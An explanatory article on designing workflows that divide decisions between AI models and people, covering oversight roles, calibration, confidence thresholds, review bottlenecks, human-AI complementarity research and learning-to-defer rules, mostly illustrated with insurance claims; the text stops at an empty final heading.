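# Designing workflows around an AI model: when to use it, override it or ignore it, and where people should decide

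## What are the possible places for a person in a workflow built around an AI model?

An AI model takes in a case and returns an answer, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, a draft reply or a piece of code. An organisation that uses one must decide which cases the model handles alone, which go to a person, what that person sees, and who may overrule whom. These decisions produce a workflow, a fixed order of steps that moves cases between a model, people and rules until there is a decision or an action. Engineers have designed such workflows for aircraft and air traffic control since the mid-twentieth century, and hospitals, public offices, fact-checkers and software teams now have to do the same.

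A pet owner sends her insurer a vet's invoice for €400. A model compares the invoice with the policy and returns a 93% probability that the claim is valid. The claims handler can use that output by acting on it and paying the claim. He can override it by considering it and deciding otherwise, perhaps because the vet's practice rang yesterday to report stolen invoice forms. Or he can ignore it and decide from the documents alone, whether or not the score was shown to him. The payment record doesn't show which of these he did, since a handler who followed the score and one who never looked at it may both pay the €400. An insurer that wants to know how often its staff override the model therefore has to log what they saw as well as what they decided.

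People disagree about how much the arrangement matters. Some hold the capability view, that results depend mainly on how good the model is, so effort should go into better models. Others hold the systems view, that results depend on the whole arrangement of model, people, rules and incentives, which an organisation must design and test together. An insurer that took the capability view would look for a model that is better at spotting forged invoices, while one that took the systems view would also ask whether news of the stolen forms reaches whoever decides the claim.

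### Seven arrangements

The table orders the arrangements by how far the person stands from the single decision, with the insurer as the example.

| The person's place | Who holds authority | What the person sees | How an error would come to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding alone | The person | The documents | A colleague's check or a customer's complaint |
| Deciding with the model's advice | The person | The documents and the model's score | The person notices that the two conflict |
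| Approving each output | The person, over a decision the model has prepared | A finished proposal to pay or refuse | The person refuses it before any money moves |
| Receiving only the cases passed on | The model for the cases it keeps, the person for the rest | The passed-on cases only | The person corrects those; nobody looks at the others |
| Watching with power to stop | The model, until the person steps in | A running list of decisions, or a dashboard | The person halts a payment in time |
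| Checking a sample afterwards | The model for each case, the person over later changes | A fraction of the finished cases | The person finds it after payment and corrects the system for later cases |
| Setting limits in advance | The person over the rules, the model within them | Past results, no live case | A limit blocks the payment, or the person tightens the limits later |

At the German insurer Allianz, claims handlers decide with advice from a tool named Insurance Copilot. It gives recommendations on motor and property claims, and the handler verifies the information and makes the final decision. Allianz's Project Nemo, launched in Australia in July 2025, is closer to approving each output. It handles claims under A$500 for food that spoiled during storms and other disasters. Seven AI agents (models that carry out a task through many actions) check the cover, verify the weather, screen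 for fraud and calculate the payout. A human adjuster then makes the payment decision, according to Coverager's *Allianz introduces agentic AI to speed up food spoilage claims*. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* adds that experienced staff always review and confirm the outcome. The handler and the adjuster formally have the same authority, but the adjuster receives a finished calculation, and agreeing with it takes far less work than building a decision from the file.

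Allianz goes further in German pet insurance. Software extracts the text of an invoice, and models check fields such as the date and policy number against the policy. If the system is uncertain, the case goes to a human expert. *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of claims were processed without a person in 2025. In selective automation like this, the model alone decides some cases, usually those where it is confident, and people decide the rest. Allianz reports speeds and shares for these systems but no error rates, so the examples show how an insurer can divide the work but not how well that division performs.

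A workflow can also require a person's approval for only some kinds of decision. In a test in six American states, Medicare, the public health insurance programme, has contractors use AI to review doctors' requests for advance approval of certain procedures and to issue initial decisions. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that a licensed clinician must sign off before any request is formally denied. The requirement covers denials, so a request may be wrongly approved without a person reviewing it.

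People can check an AI model's work afterwards, as tutors did on a university statistics course described in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on the course, whose 159 students worked through exercises with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant had behaved, which makes a minimum of 40 reviews a week in total. If every student held one conversation a week, three quarters of the conversations could go unread. A review on Friday would also come too late to correct a student whom the assistant had misled on Monday.

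One more arrangement fits none of the seven rows, because the final decision comes from a rule that combines the person's answer with the model's. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, sort most human-AI teams into three basic workflows: assistance, where the model informs a person's decision; delegation, where either the person or the model decides each case; and combination, where a formula or a vote merges the two answers. Astronomers have identified supernovae by combining volunteers' classifications with those of a neural network. An insurer could use a similar rule and pay a claim only when the handler and the model both approve it.

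### What happens if the person does nothing

A workflow may need a person's approval before each action, or it may run by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If a claims handler whose job is to approve payments goes home ill at noon, claims pile up in the first case, while payments continue in the second. Baum and Laux (2026) base their classification in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* on this difference. They describe the person whose approval is needed as a gate and the person who can only intervene as a switch. The usual terms are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", but many writers use them loosely for both roles.

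Baum and Laux count control as real-time if the person can act before a decision takes effect, regardless of how much time has passed. An insurer that holds all payments until evening so that someone can review the batch and strike out the bad ones still has real-time control. Once the insurer has paid, a review can only change how the system treats later claims. Setting limits in advance also works on later claims, and sometimes it is the only control left. Their example is a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency too fast for the driver to supervise, though someone can adjust the sensitivity that triggers the braking. The same car may ask the driver to confirm each lane change and choose its own route unless the driver objects, so one person can occupy three of the seven places in a single journey.

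Baum and Laux argue against reading the table as a scale of safety with the gate at the safe end. A person who must click "approve" on every case and does so by routine is a gate but provides no oversight, and a well-prepared person with a working switch may protect people better. Requiring a human signature therefore fixes the person's place in the workflow but does little to determine what they contribute. This argument is conceptual and isn't backed by measurements.

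Large organisations seldom put people in only one place in the workflow. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone has the task of monitoring an AI system and intervening when its processes, outputs or context create risks. It describes three layers of oversight, mostly with examples from radiology. A radiologist corrects an error in the AI-generated report on one patient. A system designer watches for drift, a gradual change in the model's accuracy, across many patients, and may retrain the model. A compliance officer in the hospital can order such retraining on the basis of patient reports. The radiologist may be unable to see a slow decline that is clear in the monthly figures, but those figures come too late to help the patient being examined today.

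### Authority and information

Gaube and colleagues note that a person can intervene only if they have both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the control to do something about it. A designer provides for these separately, through information and authority. Authority is the power to make a decision stand. Information is what the person can see when deciding: the documents, the model's answer, its confidence, its reasons, or none of the model's output.

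A person can have either one without the other. An adjuster who must approve every payout but sees only a green tick and an amount has full authority but almost no information to base a decision on. The statistics tutors had the reverse problem. They read whole conversations, but the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it change what students saw, and it went into the model only once during the three months. Faas and colleagues found that the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, even after the researchers improved the interface.

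Seeing a model's output can reduce a person's errors or increase them, so *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) treats showing it as a choice to make case by case. The paper measures the output's value as the person's expected error without it minus their expected error with it. Suppose insurance claims handlers misjudge 20% of surgery claims unaided and 12% when they see the model's score. The score's value is eight percentage points, so the insurer should show it. If their errors on dental claims rise from 10% to 14% when they see the score, its value is minus four points, and the insurer should hide it. The handler decides the claim in both cases. Designers can also withhold the score to make sure that people ignore the model, which may be hard to do once they have read its answer.

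### Confidence, thresholds and two kinds of error

A workflow that passes only some cases to a person needs a way to pick them. The choice is usually based on the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, such as the 93% on the vet's invoice. How far that figure can be trusted depends on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If the insurer collects 100 answers given with 90% confidence, about 90 should be right. If only 70 are, the model is overconfident, and a rule based on its confidence will let through more mistakes than the insurer planned for.

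Good calibration does not guarantee that a model's probabilities are useful, or that they are accurate for every type of case. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a grouping of the cases. Within each group, the model's stated probability must equal the actual frequency. The weakest version puts all cases in one group. If 950 of 1,000 claims are valid, a model that returns "95% valid" for every claim is calibrated in that sense but useless for choosing which to check. An average can also hide differences between types of case. If a model gives 300 answers at 90% confidence and 270 are right, it may have got 190 of 200 dog claims right but only 80 of 100 cat claims, so 90% is too low for dogs and too high for cats.

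A threshold turns the model's confidence into a rule. Say the insurer automatically pays any claim the model is at least 90% confident is valid and sends the rest to a handler. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are invalid, and that the rule sends 100 claims to the handler, 40 invalid and 60 valid. The 60 valid claims are false positives, because the system flagged them for the handler although nothing was wrong. The 10 invalid claims it paid are false negatives, because it should have flagged them.

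Raising the threshold to 95% might send 200 claims to a handler, including 46 of the invalid ones. False negatives would fall from 10 to 4, and false positives would rise from 60 to 154. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the rule. Which result is better depends on what each kind of error costs and on review capacity, the number of cases people can examine carefully in the time they have. A handler who has time for 100 claims but receives 200 cannot examine them all carefully. Auditing a sample of the paid claims afterwards would catch few of the errors. If the insurer audits a random 45 of the 900 claims it paid automatically under the lower threshold, it can expect to find an average of 0.5 invalid claims.

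A threshold on the model's confidence also doesn't account for how likely the handler is to be right. He may know about the stolen invoice forms, which aren't in the model's data, or he may be worse than the model at reading scanned invoices. A fuller rule compares the model's chance of being right with the handler's.

### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

The standard starting point for dividing work between people and machines is Fitts (1951), *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, a report from the early years of radar and computing, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint its list of abilities in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great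 deal for long periods and recalling what is relevant, reasoning from particulars to general rules, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at fast and forceful responses, routine repetition, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once.

Taken literally, the list implies that a designer should give each task to whichever side does it better. Several entries are now out of date, especially pattern perception. Fitts's team expected this and wrote that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. Later critics objected to the method itself. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study safety in complex systems, argued that handing a task to a machine changes the job that remains and creates new strengths and weaknesses, rather than simply removing a human weakness. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that the effort had been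 "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a broadly accurate description of what engineers do automate, but they say outright that, read this way, it is not meant to guide engineering decisions, which limits its use to someone designing a workflow.

The rest of the 1951 report has lasted better. It listed four possible roles for the air traffic controller: no role, under fully automatic control; monitoring an automatic system; performing the critical functions of a semi-automatic system; and keeping primary control with the help of good data displays. It also urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it breaks down.

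In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a scale of ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer acting entirely on its own. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the idea by rating four stages of a task separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Project Nemo would score high on the first two stages, since its agents collect and analyse the facts, and much lower on the third, where the adjuster chooses, so no single level describes the whole system. Baum and Laux point out that the scale is weak between levels five and six. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, while at level six it acts unless the person vetoes in time. The difference is larger than one step on the scale implies, because at level six the action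 goes ahead even if the person does nothing.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents and names five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to work without the user, and treats this as a decision separate from how capable the agent is. For example, developers can make a highly capable agent ask permission before every action, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task.

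## Why is a better model not always enough?

People who hold the capability view expect the division of work between people and models to matter less with every new model. They argue that once a model makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it, the check takes time and reintroduces errors.

### The case for putting the effort into the model

Models can change within months, but organisations usually take longer. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) gives an example from mathematics of how quickly an expectation can become outdated. Betting markets predicted that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would be proved in 2035. A few weeks later, a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved it.

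An office process can become outdated too. Suppose an insurer finds that its model misreads 8% of handwritten invoices while its clerks misread 3%, so it sends all of them to the clerks. If next year's model misreads only 1%, this rule will cause errors, and nobody will notice unless someone repeats the comparison. Software teams have experienced something similar. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for the company's coding agent, recalls that engineers' time used to be the expensive part of building software and that teams planned everything around that cost. Her own team changed its processes and structure once agents became the normal way to write code.

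*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes the argument furthest. In code review, a second programmer reads a change before it goes into the product to find defects, enforce a common style, pass on knowledge and keep the team aware of what is changing. The paper argues that agents can now do all of this more cheaply than people. It also argues that if agents write the code and people must still review it, the firm gets "the appearance of assurance" while finished work piles up waiting for review.

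Removing the human reviewer, as this argument proposes, also changes the workflow. The two views differ more clearly in their predictions about upgrades. On the capability view, two insurers with the same model should get similar results, and both should improve when a better model comes out. On the systems view, their results should differ depending on who sees what and who can overrule whom, and an upgrade should achieve little if it speeds up a step that wasn't holding the work back.

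### Ten hours to produce, five to review

Suppose a report takes 10 hours to write and 5 to review. A model that writes ten times faster cuts the total from 15 hours to 6. A model that writes instantly cuts it only to 5, because the review still takes 5 hours. In general, if production takes P hours, review takes R hours and the model speeds up production by a factor of s, the total is P/s + R, which never falls below R however large s becomes. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, which describes the gain from speeding up one part of a program.

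| What changes | Hours to produce | Hours to review | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| The model produces ten times faster | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The model produces instantly | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten times faster, and the firm halves the review time | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Ten times faster, but the drafts are harder to check | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Once the firm has the model that is ten times faster, halving the review time would save 2.5 hours, while making the model infinitely fast would save only one. The firm might halve the review time by having the model mark its sources, or by reviewing only the parts that matter. A faster model can also save less time overall if its drafts take longer to review because they are longer or contain subtler mistakes.

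The limit is tighter for a steady stream of reports. Suppose one employee writes and another reviews. Without the model, the writer finishes one report every ten hours, and the reviewer, who could review two in that time, is idle half the time. With the tenfold model, the writer finishes ten reports every ten hours but the reviewer still finishes two, so output doubles and eight reports are added to the backlog. The reviewer can keep up by spending one hour on each report instead of five. The firm's figures will then show a tenfold gain in output but not the loss of care in reviewing.

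Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a bottleneck of this kind in software companies. The two Harvard economists used records from Jellyfish, an analytics platform for engineering teams. The August version of their paper covers 300 million events, such as code changes, task tickets and calendar entries, at 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, the economists could compare changes at firms that had just adopted a tool with changes over the same months at firms that had not, a method called staggered difference-in-differences.

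Both coding assistants and coding agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. With agents, code review was the obstacle. Reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. This resembles the last row of the table, in which faster production also makes the review longer. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a November update that extends the data to 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. The method assumes that early and late adopters would have developed alike without the tools, which may not hold if, for example, fast-growing firms adopt first. Still, the data cover hundreds of firms, and in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) also name human attention as the bottleneck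 at their own company.

Both camps can use this result. *The End of Code Review* describes the same queue and proposes letting agents do the reviewing. If an agent also reviewed ten times faster than a person, the 15 hours would shrink to 1.5. Most of the remaining gain therefore depends on how the firm handles review, but the arithmetic doesn't prove that a person must do it. Handing review to an agent is safe only if that agent catches the first one's mistakes, and two agents built on the same model may well overlook the same defect.

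There is also less evidence from software for keeping people in the review than one might expect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about operating "the system around the model", bases its advice on reviewing under time pressure on an experiment with pathologists. It acknowledges that the experiment did not involve software review, and that its 1983 source on supervising automation concerns industrial settings and applies to code only by analogy.

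### When the pair does worse than its better half

A person and a model show complementarity if they do better together than either would alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested how often that happens. They registered their method in advance, searched three research databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept the experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. This left 106 experiments with 370 results.

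On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a loss of 2.3 points. Martech Zone, a marketing site, reports the result as "worse outcomes than either working alone", which is a misreading, because the combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

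In one of the experiments, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI's help, but the AI alone got 73%, so a hotel site that wanted the most accurate filter would have done better using only the AI. In another, people sorted pictures of birds. They got 81% right alone and the AI got 73%, but together they got 90%.

These two examples follow the main pattern in the data. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging whether to trust themselves or the model.

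Results also varied by type of task. The combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on decision tasks, such as making a diagnosis or a forecast, but gained 0.19 on creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the gain is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. The difference between the two types of task is statistically more certain than the gain.

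The search for studies ended less than four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, so the averages are weak evidence about the models that organisations use now. The difference between tasks where people were stronger and tasks where the model was stronger may last longer. That is awkward for anyone who wants to keep a person in charge of every decision, because as models overtake people on more tasks, more workflows will resemble the hotel reviews than the birds.

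In more than 95% of the systems tested, the model gave advice and a person made the final decision. The meta-analysis therefore provides strong evidence about one of the seven arrangements in the table at the start and very little about the other six. Someone who holds the systems view can accept all its results and still conclude that the designers chose the wrong arrangement for tasks where the AI outperformed people.

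The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises a 2025 study that supports the same conclusion. Researchers analysed over 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models had made from more than 2,100 realistic written cases. They combined the answers mathematically, so no doctor had to decide whether to believe a machine. Mixed groups were more accurate than medical professionals alone or AI systems alone. Adding one AI model to a group of people improved accuracy, and so did adding people to a group of models. But the study did not test the method on patients in a clinic, and a hospital that wanted several opinions on every case would have to pay for them.

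### What a person has to add

The Max Planck researchers attribute their result to people and models making systematically different errors, which cancelled out. To see why this matters, suppose a model and a claims handler each judge whether 100 insurance claims are valid. The model is right about 90 of them and the handler about 80.

If the handler's 20 mistakes on 100 claims include all 10 of the model's, he can't correct any of the model's mistakes, and together they can get at most 90 claims right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 2 claims, and at least one will be right on the other 98. But getting 98 right would take someone who always knows which one is right when they disagree.

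They disagree on 26 claims, and the model is right on 18 of those. Suppose the handler sticks to his own answer in half of the disagreements and chooses which ones no better than chance. The pair then gets 13 of the 26 right, plus the 72 claims that both got right, for a total of 85. That is better than the handler alone but worse than the model alone, as with the hotel reviews.

Suppose a model judges 98 of 100 claims correctly, and a human handler judges 80 correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the handler can correct an average of 1.6 of the model's judgments per 100 claims, but he can also spoil 19.6. This calculation is the strongest numerical argument for the view that a more capable model is enough. The handler would improve the results only if he were right in more than half of the cases where he overruled the model.

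He can do that if he has information the model lacks. The handler from the first section, who had heard that someone stole a vet's invoice forms, could reject claims on those forms and leave everything else to the model. Even a model that read invoices perfectly would accept a stolen form if nothing on the page showed it was stolen. Nalisnick and colleagues make the same point mathematically. Any set of data has a best possible prediction, and a person can beat it only by using information from outside that data. Their example is a doctor who has looked after a patient for years.

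Connecting the model to the phone log sometimes removes the handler's advantage, as a supporter of the capability view could point out. In other cases, nobody has written the information down, or recording it would be illegal or unacceptable to the customer. Either way, the insurer has to find out what information its handlers have that the model lacks, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

People and models can also make different errors when they read the same documents, and combining their judgments can take advantage of that. Nalisnick and colleagues examine a formula by Kerrigan and colleagues that combines the model's probability with the person's track record. Say the model gives a claim a 70% chance of being valid, but the handler rejects it. In the past, he has rejected 80% of invalid claims and 10% of valid ones. The formula multiplies 0.3 by 0.8 for "invalid", giving 0.24,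 and 0.7 by 0.1 for "valid", giving 0.07. The combined probability that the claim is invalid is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%.

This is correct only if the handler's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If smudged invoices make both of them suspicious, the formula counts the same smudge twice. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that as the model gets closer to the best possible prediction, the independence assumption breaks down and the combined probabilities become less reliable. Their experiments with people's labels for images agree with the proof. A formula that worked well with last year's model may therefore need replacing when the insurer buys a better model. Nalisnick and colleagues also cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that no nontrivial fixed rule for merging well-calibrated predictions can guarantee a result at least as good as the worse of them.

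Improving a model can make the team of person and model perform worse, as happened in a user study by Bansal and colleagues that Nalisnick and colleagues mention. Habit could be one cause. A claims handler who has learned that the old model misreads dates might keep checking dates, which the new model reads perfectly, and miss its rarer mistakes in policy numbers.

### Companies that changed the jobs as well

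Laboratory experiments keep jobs fixed, but a company can change them. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists held 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use its model Claude and recorded about 300 uses of AI. They found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around the model.

*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes two forms this took. Some companies widened jobs so that one employee could complete a piece of work from start to finish, which removes the handovers between departments. Others moved staff to the tasks that models could not do and that now delayed everything else, such as code review, judgment in sales and strategic decisions. In the example of the report that takes ten hours to write, the equivalent would be moving the writer to reviewing.

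Interviewees also described new queues. At one firm, enthusiastic users flooded the IT department with requests they had written with AI, including one employee's "seven-page instructions". Using AI saved the employee writing time but left the IT department with more to read. Managers who imposed automation from above sometimes met resistance from the experts whose knowledge the new workflow needed.

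One case fits the capability view better. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, describes a company that cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent began checking documents against its approval rules. The model removed the bottleneck by taking over much of the reviewing. But the company already had rules that an agent could apply. A company whose reviewers decided by experience would have had to write such rules first.

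Neely calls the study "a signal rather than a census", and there are good reasons not to claim more for it. All the companies were customers of the firm that interviewed them. Faisal notes that the researchers chose them for variety rather than to represent the economy, and companies that had tried Claude and given it up were not in the sample. The interviewees reported the value of each use themselves.

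There was also no comparison group of similar companies that used the same model without reorganising. Perhaps reorganising made AI more valuable. But managers may also reorganise only around uses that already look promising, or well-run companies may be good at both reorganising and using AI. The finding is also convenient for a vendor, since it suggests that disappointed customers should look at their own organisation. Separating these explanations would require comparing whole workflows directly, as researchers have done in breast cancer screening.

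### Whether organisations set the pace

The same disagreement exists at the scale of whole economies. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate, superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in the models will.

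Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. Technological determinists believe that superintelligence will overcome such limits. The paper's writers count many heads of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics. The other group treats existing professions and procedures as fixed and wants the technology to fit them. In medicine, determinists expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon. The other group replies that drug discovery was never the bottleneck, since clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but object that the conversation usually stops there, without asking whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing or whether regulators could work differently. The equivalent for a hospital or an insurer is to ask why the slow step is slow before buying a model that speeds up a different one.

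Others reply that more capable models may overcome these bottlenecks. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the 2025 essay, says that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That claim about the essay's readers doesn't answer the argument about bottlenecks. A better reply is that models may take over the slow steps too, or that new firms built around AI may replace the ones that can't reorganise.

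Mollick's reports from executives give this some support. They tell him that at almost every company that has adopted AI aggressively, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive within a year. But they also describe infighting and confusion instead of a company-wide boom. Mollick attributes this to tools designed for one user at a time, which leave a company of 10,000 employees with 10,000 private AI accounts and no organisational advantage. These are impressions from conversations, and no measurements support the productivity figures.

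How much a better model helps depends largely on what the slow step consists of. Code review is mostly reading and thinking, and a model that reads and thinks well enough can do it. But a better drug-design model does not shorten a trial that follows patients for five years. The trial can become shorter only if a regulator agrees to accept other evidence. A pet insurance claim can contain both kinds of delay. A model may check the invoice in seconds, and the insurer may then wait three days for the vet to call back.

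Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between models' progress on tasks with easily verified results, which has been rapid, and their progress on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether agents can carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Those results may not hold for next year's agents, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with improved models.

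## How should a system decide which cases go to the model and which to a person?

A routing rule sends each case to the model, to a person or to both. Engineers call it deferral when the system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. A confidence threshold like the insurer's is a simple routing rule, but it can send people cases that are even harder for them than for the model.

### Cases to keep away from the model

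Some cases should go to a person before the model computes anything. A pet insurer's model trained on invoices for dogs and cats will still return a probability for a parrot's invoice. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to withhold a prediction. Novelty rejection is for cases unlike the training data, which may come from a rare situation, a broken sensor, someone trying to fool the model or a gradual change in the world. Ambiguity rejection is for familiar cases that the model can't classify reliably. If the valid and invalid invoices in some group look identical, more examples won't help, because the data don't contain whatever distinguishes them.

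An organisation can catch unfamiliar cases by putting a separate filter in front of the model that lets through only cases resembling the training data. The filter works with any model, including one already in use, and staff can easily see why a case never reached the model. But it doesn't use the model's output, so it can't pick out the familiar cases that the model gets wrong. The filter can include simple rules, such as sending claims for parrots and claims without a policy number straight to a handler.

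Facts that only a person has are harder to filter for, because nothing in the file shows that they exist. Doctors can assess acute bleeding in the stomach or gut with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, whose nine variables don't include whether the patient takes blood thinners. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that doctors may also consider this. A workflow therefore needs a way for people to take cases away from the model. A claims handler who takes the call about a vet's stolen invoice forms should be able to mark that vet's claims so that the model doesn't decide them.

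### When the model should abstain

For the cases that pass the filter, the oldest routing rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters in the 1950s and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Chow's rule compares the average penalty for answering with the penalty for declining. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and declining has a penalty of c, between 0 and 1. If the model gives its best answer a probability of p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. The model should therefore decline when 1 − p is at least c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the same rule as declining when p is at most 1 − c.

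*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c set to 0.2. The model answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and declines in between. A probability of 88% leads to the same decision as 96%, so the model's probabilities only have to put each case on the correct side of each threshold.

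An insurer can work out c from its own costs. If paying an invalid claim costs €400 and a handler's review costs €20, c is 20/400, or 0.05. The insurer should then pay automatically only when the model's confidence that the claim is valid is above 95%. If a review costs €40, the threshold falls to 90%.

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case the model declines, which is a weakness because real handlers are better at some kinds of claim than at others. A uniform penalty would be right if the handler made mistakes equally often on every kind of claim.

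### Comparing the model with the person

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) uses skin cancer to show why the decision should depend on the doctor's accuracy as well as the model's. A model may pass melanomas without pigment to a doctor because it has learned that it is very inaccurate on them. If the doctor is even less accurate, the patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. There may also be illnesses the doctor knows so well that the model should pass them on even when it is fairly confident. In Madras and colleagues' approach, which they called learning to defer, the system uses records of people's decisions, along with the correct answers, to learn when to hand over a case. They prove that rejection with a fixed penalty, as in Chow's rule, is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input.

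*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best possible rule when all errors are equally bad. The system should defer to the person on any case where the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. This minimizes the expected error, which is 1 minus the probability that whoever decides is right.

Mozannar and Sontag also allow for a penalty for asking the person. If an error has a penalty of 1 and a review has a penalty of c, the system should defer when p(person) − p(model) is at least c. If the person is always right, p(person) is 1 and the condition becomes p(model) ≤ 1 − c, which is Chow's rule again.

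Assigning each case to whoever is more likely to be right can reverse the decisions a confidence threshold would make. Suppose the model is 70% likely to be right about a surgery claim and 92% likely to be right about a dental claim. A confidence threshold of 80% would send the surgery claim to the handler and leave the dental claim with the model. But if handlers are right about 65% of such surgery claims and 97% of such dental claims, the insurer should leave the surgery claim with the model and send the dental claim to the handler.

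### Ten thousand cases

An insurer has 10,000 claims and has measured how often its model and its handlers get each kind wrong.

| Group | Claims | Model's error rate | People's error rate | Model's errors | People's errors | Errors saved per 100 claims handed over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 7,000 | 1% | 4% | 70 | 280 | −3 |
| Middling | 2,000 | 10% | 8% | 200 | 160 | 2 |
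| Hard | 1,000 | 35% | 15% | 350 | 150 | 20 |
| All | 10,000 | 6.2% | 5.9% | 620 | 590 | 0.3 |

Handling every claim alone, the model makes 620 errors and people make 590. The best routing leaves the easy claims with the model and sends the rest to people, which gives 70 + 160 + 150 = 380 errors. People then review 3,000 claims instead of 10,000. The total is lower partly because they no longer make mistakes on easy claims that the model would have got right.

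If the handlers have time for only 1,000 reviews, they should review the hard claims. The total is then 70 + 200 + 150 = 420 errors. These first 1,000 reviews remove 200 errors, and the next 2,000 would remove only 40 more. Reviewing 1,000 claims picked at random would remove an average of 3 errors.

The best routing depends on the gap between the model's error rate and people's. In this example, a rule that looked only at the model's error rate would give the same routing, because the model's worst claims are also the ones where people help most. But if people got 40% of the hard claims wrong instead of 15%, that rule would still send them the hard claims. The result would be 70 + 200 + 400 = 670 errors, 50 more than the model makes alone. Sending people 1,000 of the middling claims instead would give 70 + 100 + 80 + 350 = 600.

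Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, found a similar pattern in real medical data, using photographs of the back of the eye that doctors examine for damage caused by diabetes. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone about 4%. Dividing the images between them in the best way lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, but far more than usual on a small set.

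Part of that gain came from the time the doctors saved. If the algorithm takes the easy images, two or three doctors can look at each of the remaining ones. Raghu and colleagues could measure this because each test image already had grades from several doctors. They suggest that work on dividing up the cases might now improve results more than further work on the predictions, because researchers had put much less effort into dividing up the cases.

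### Unequal costs and limited time

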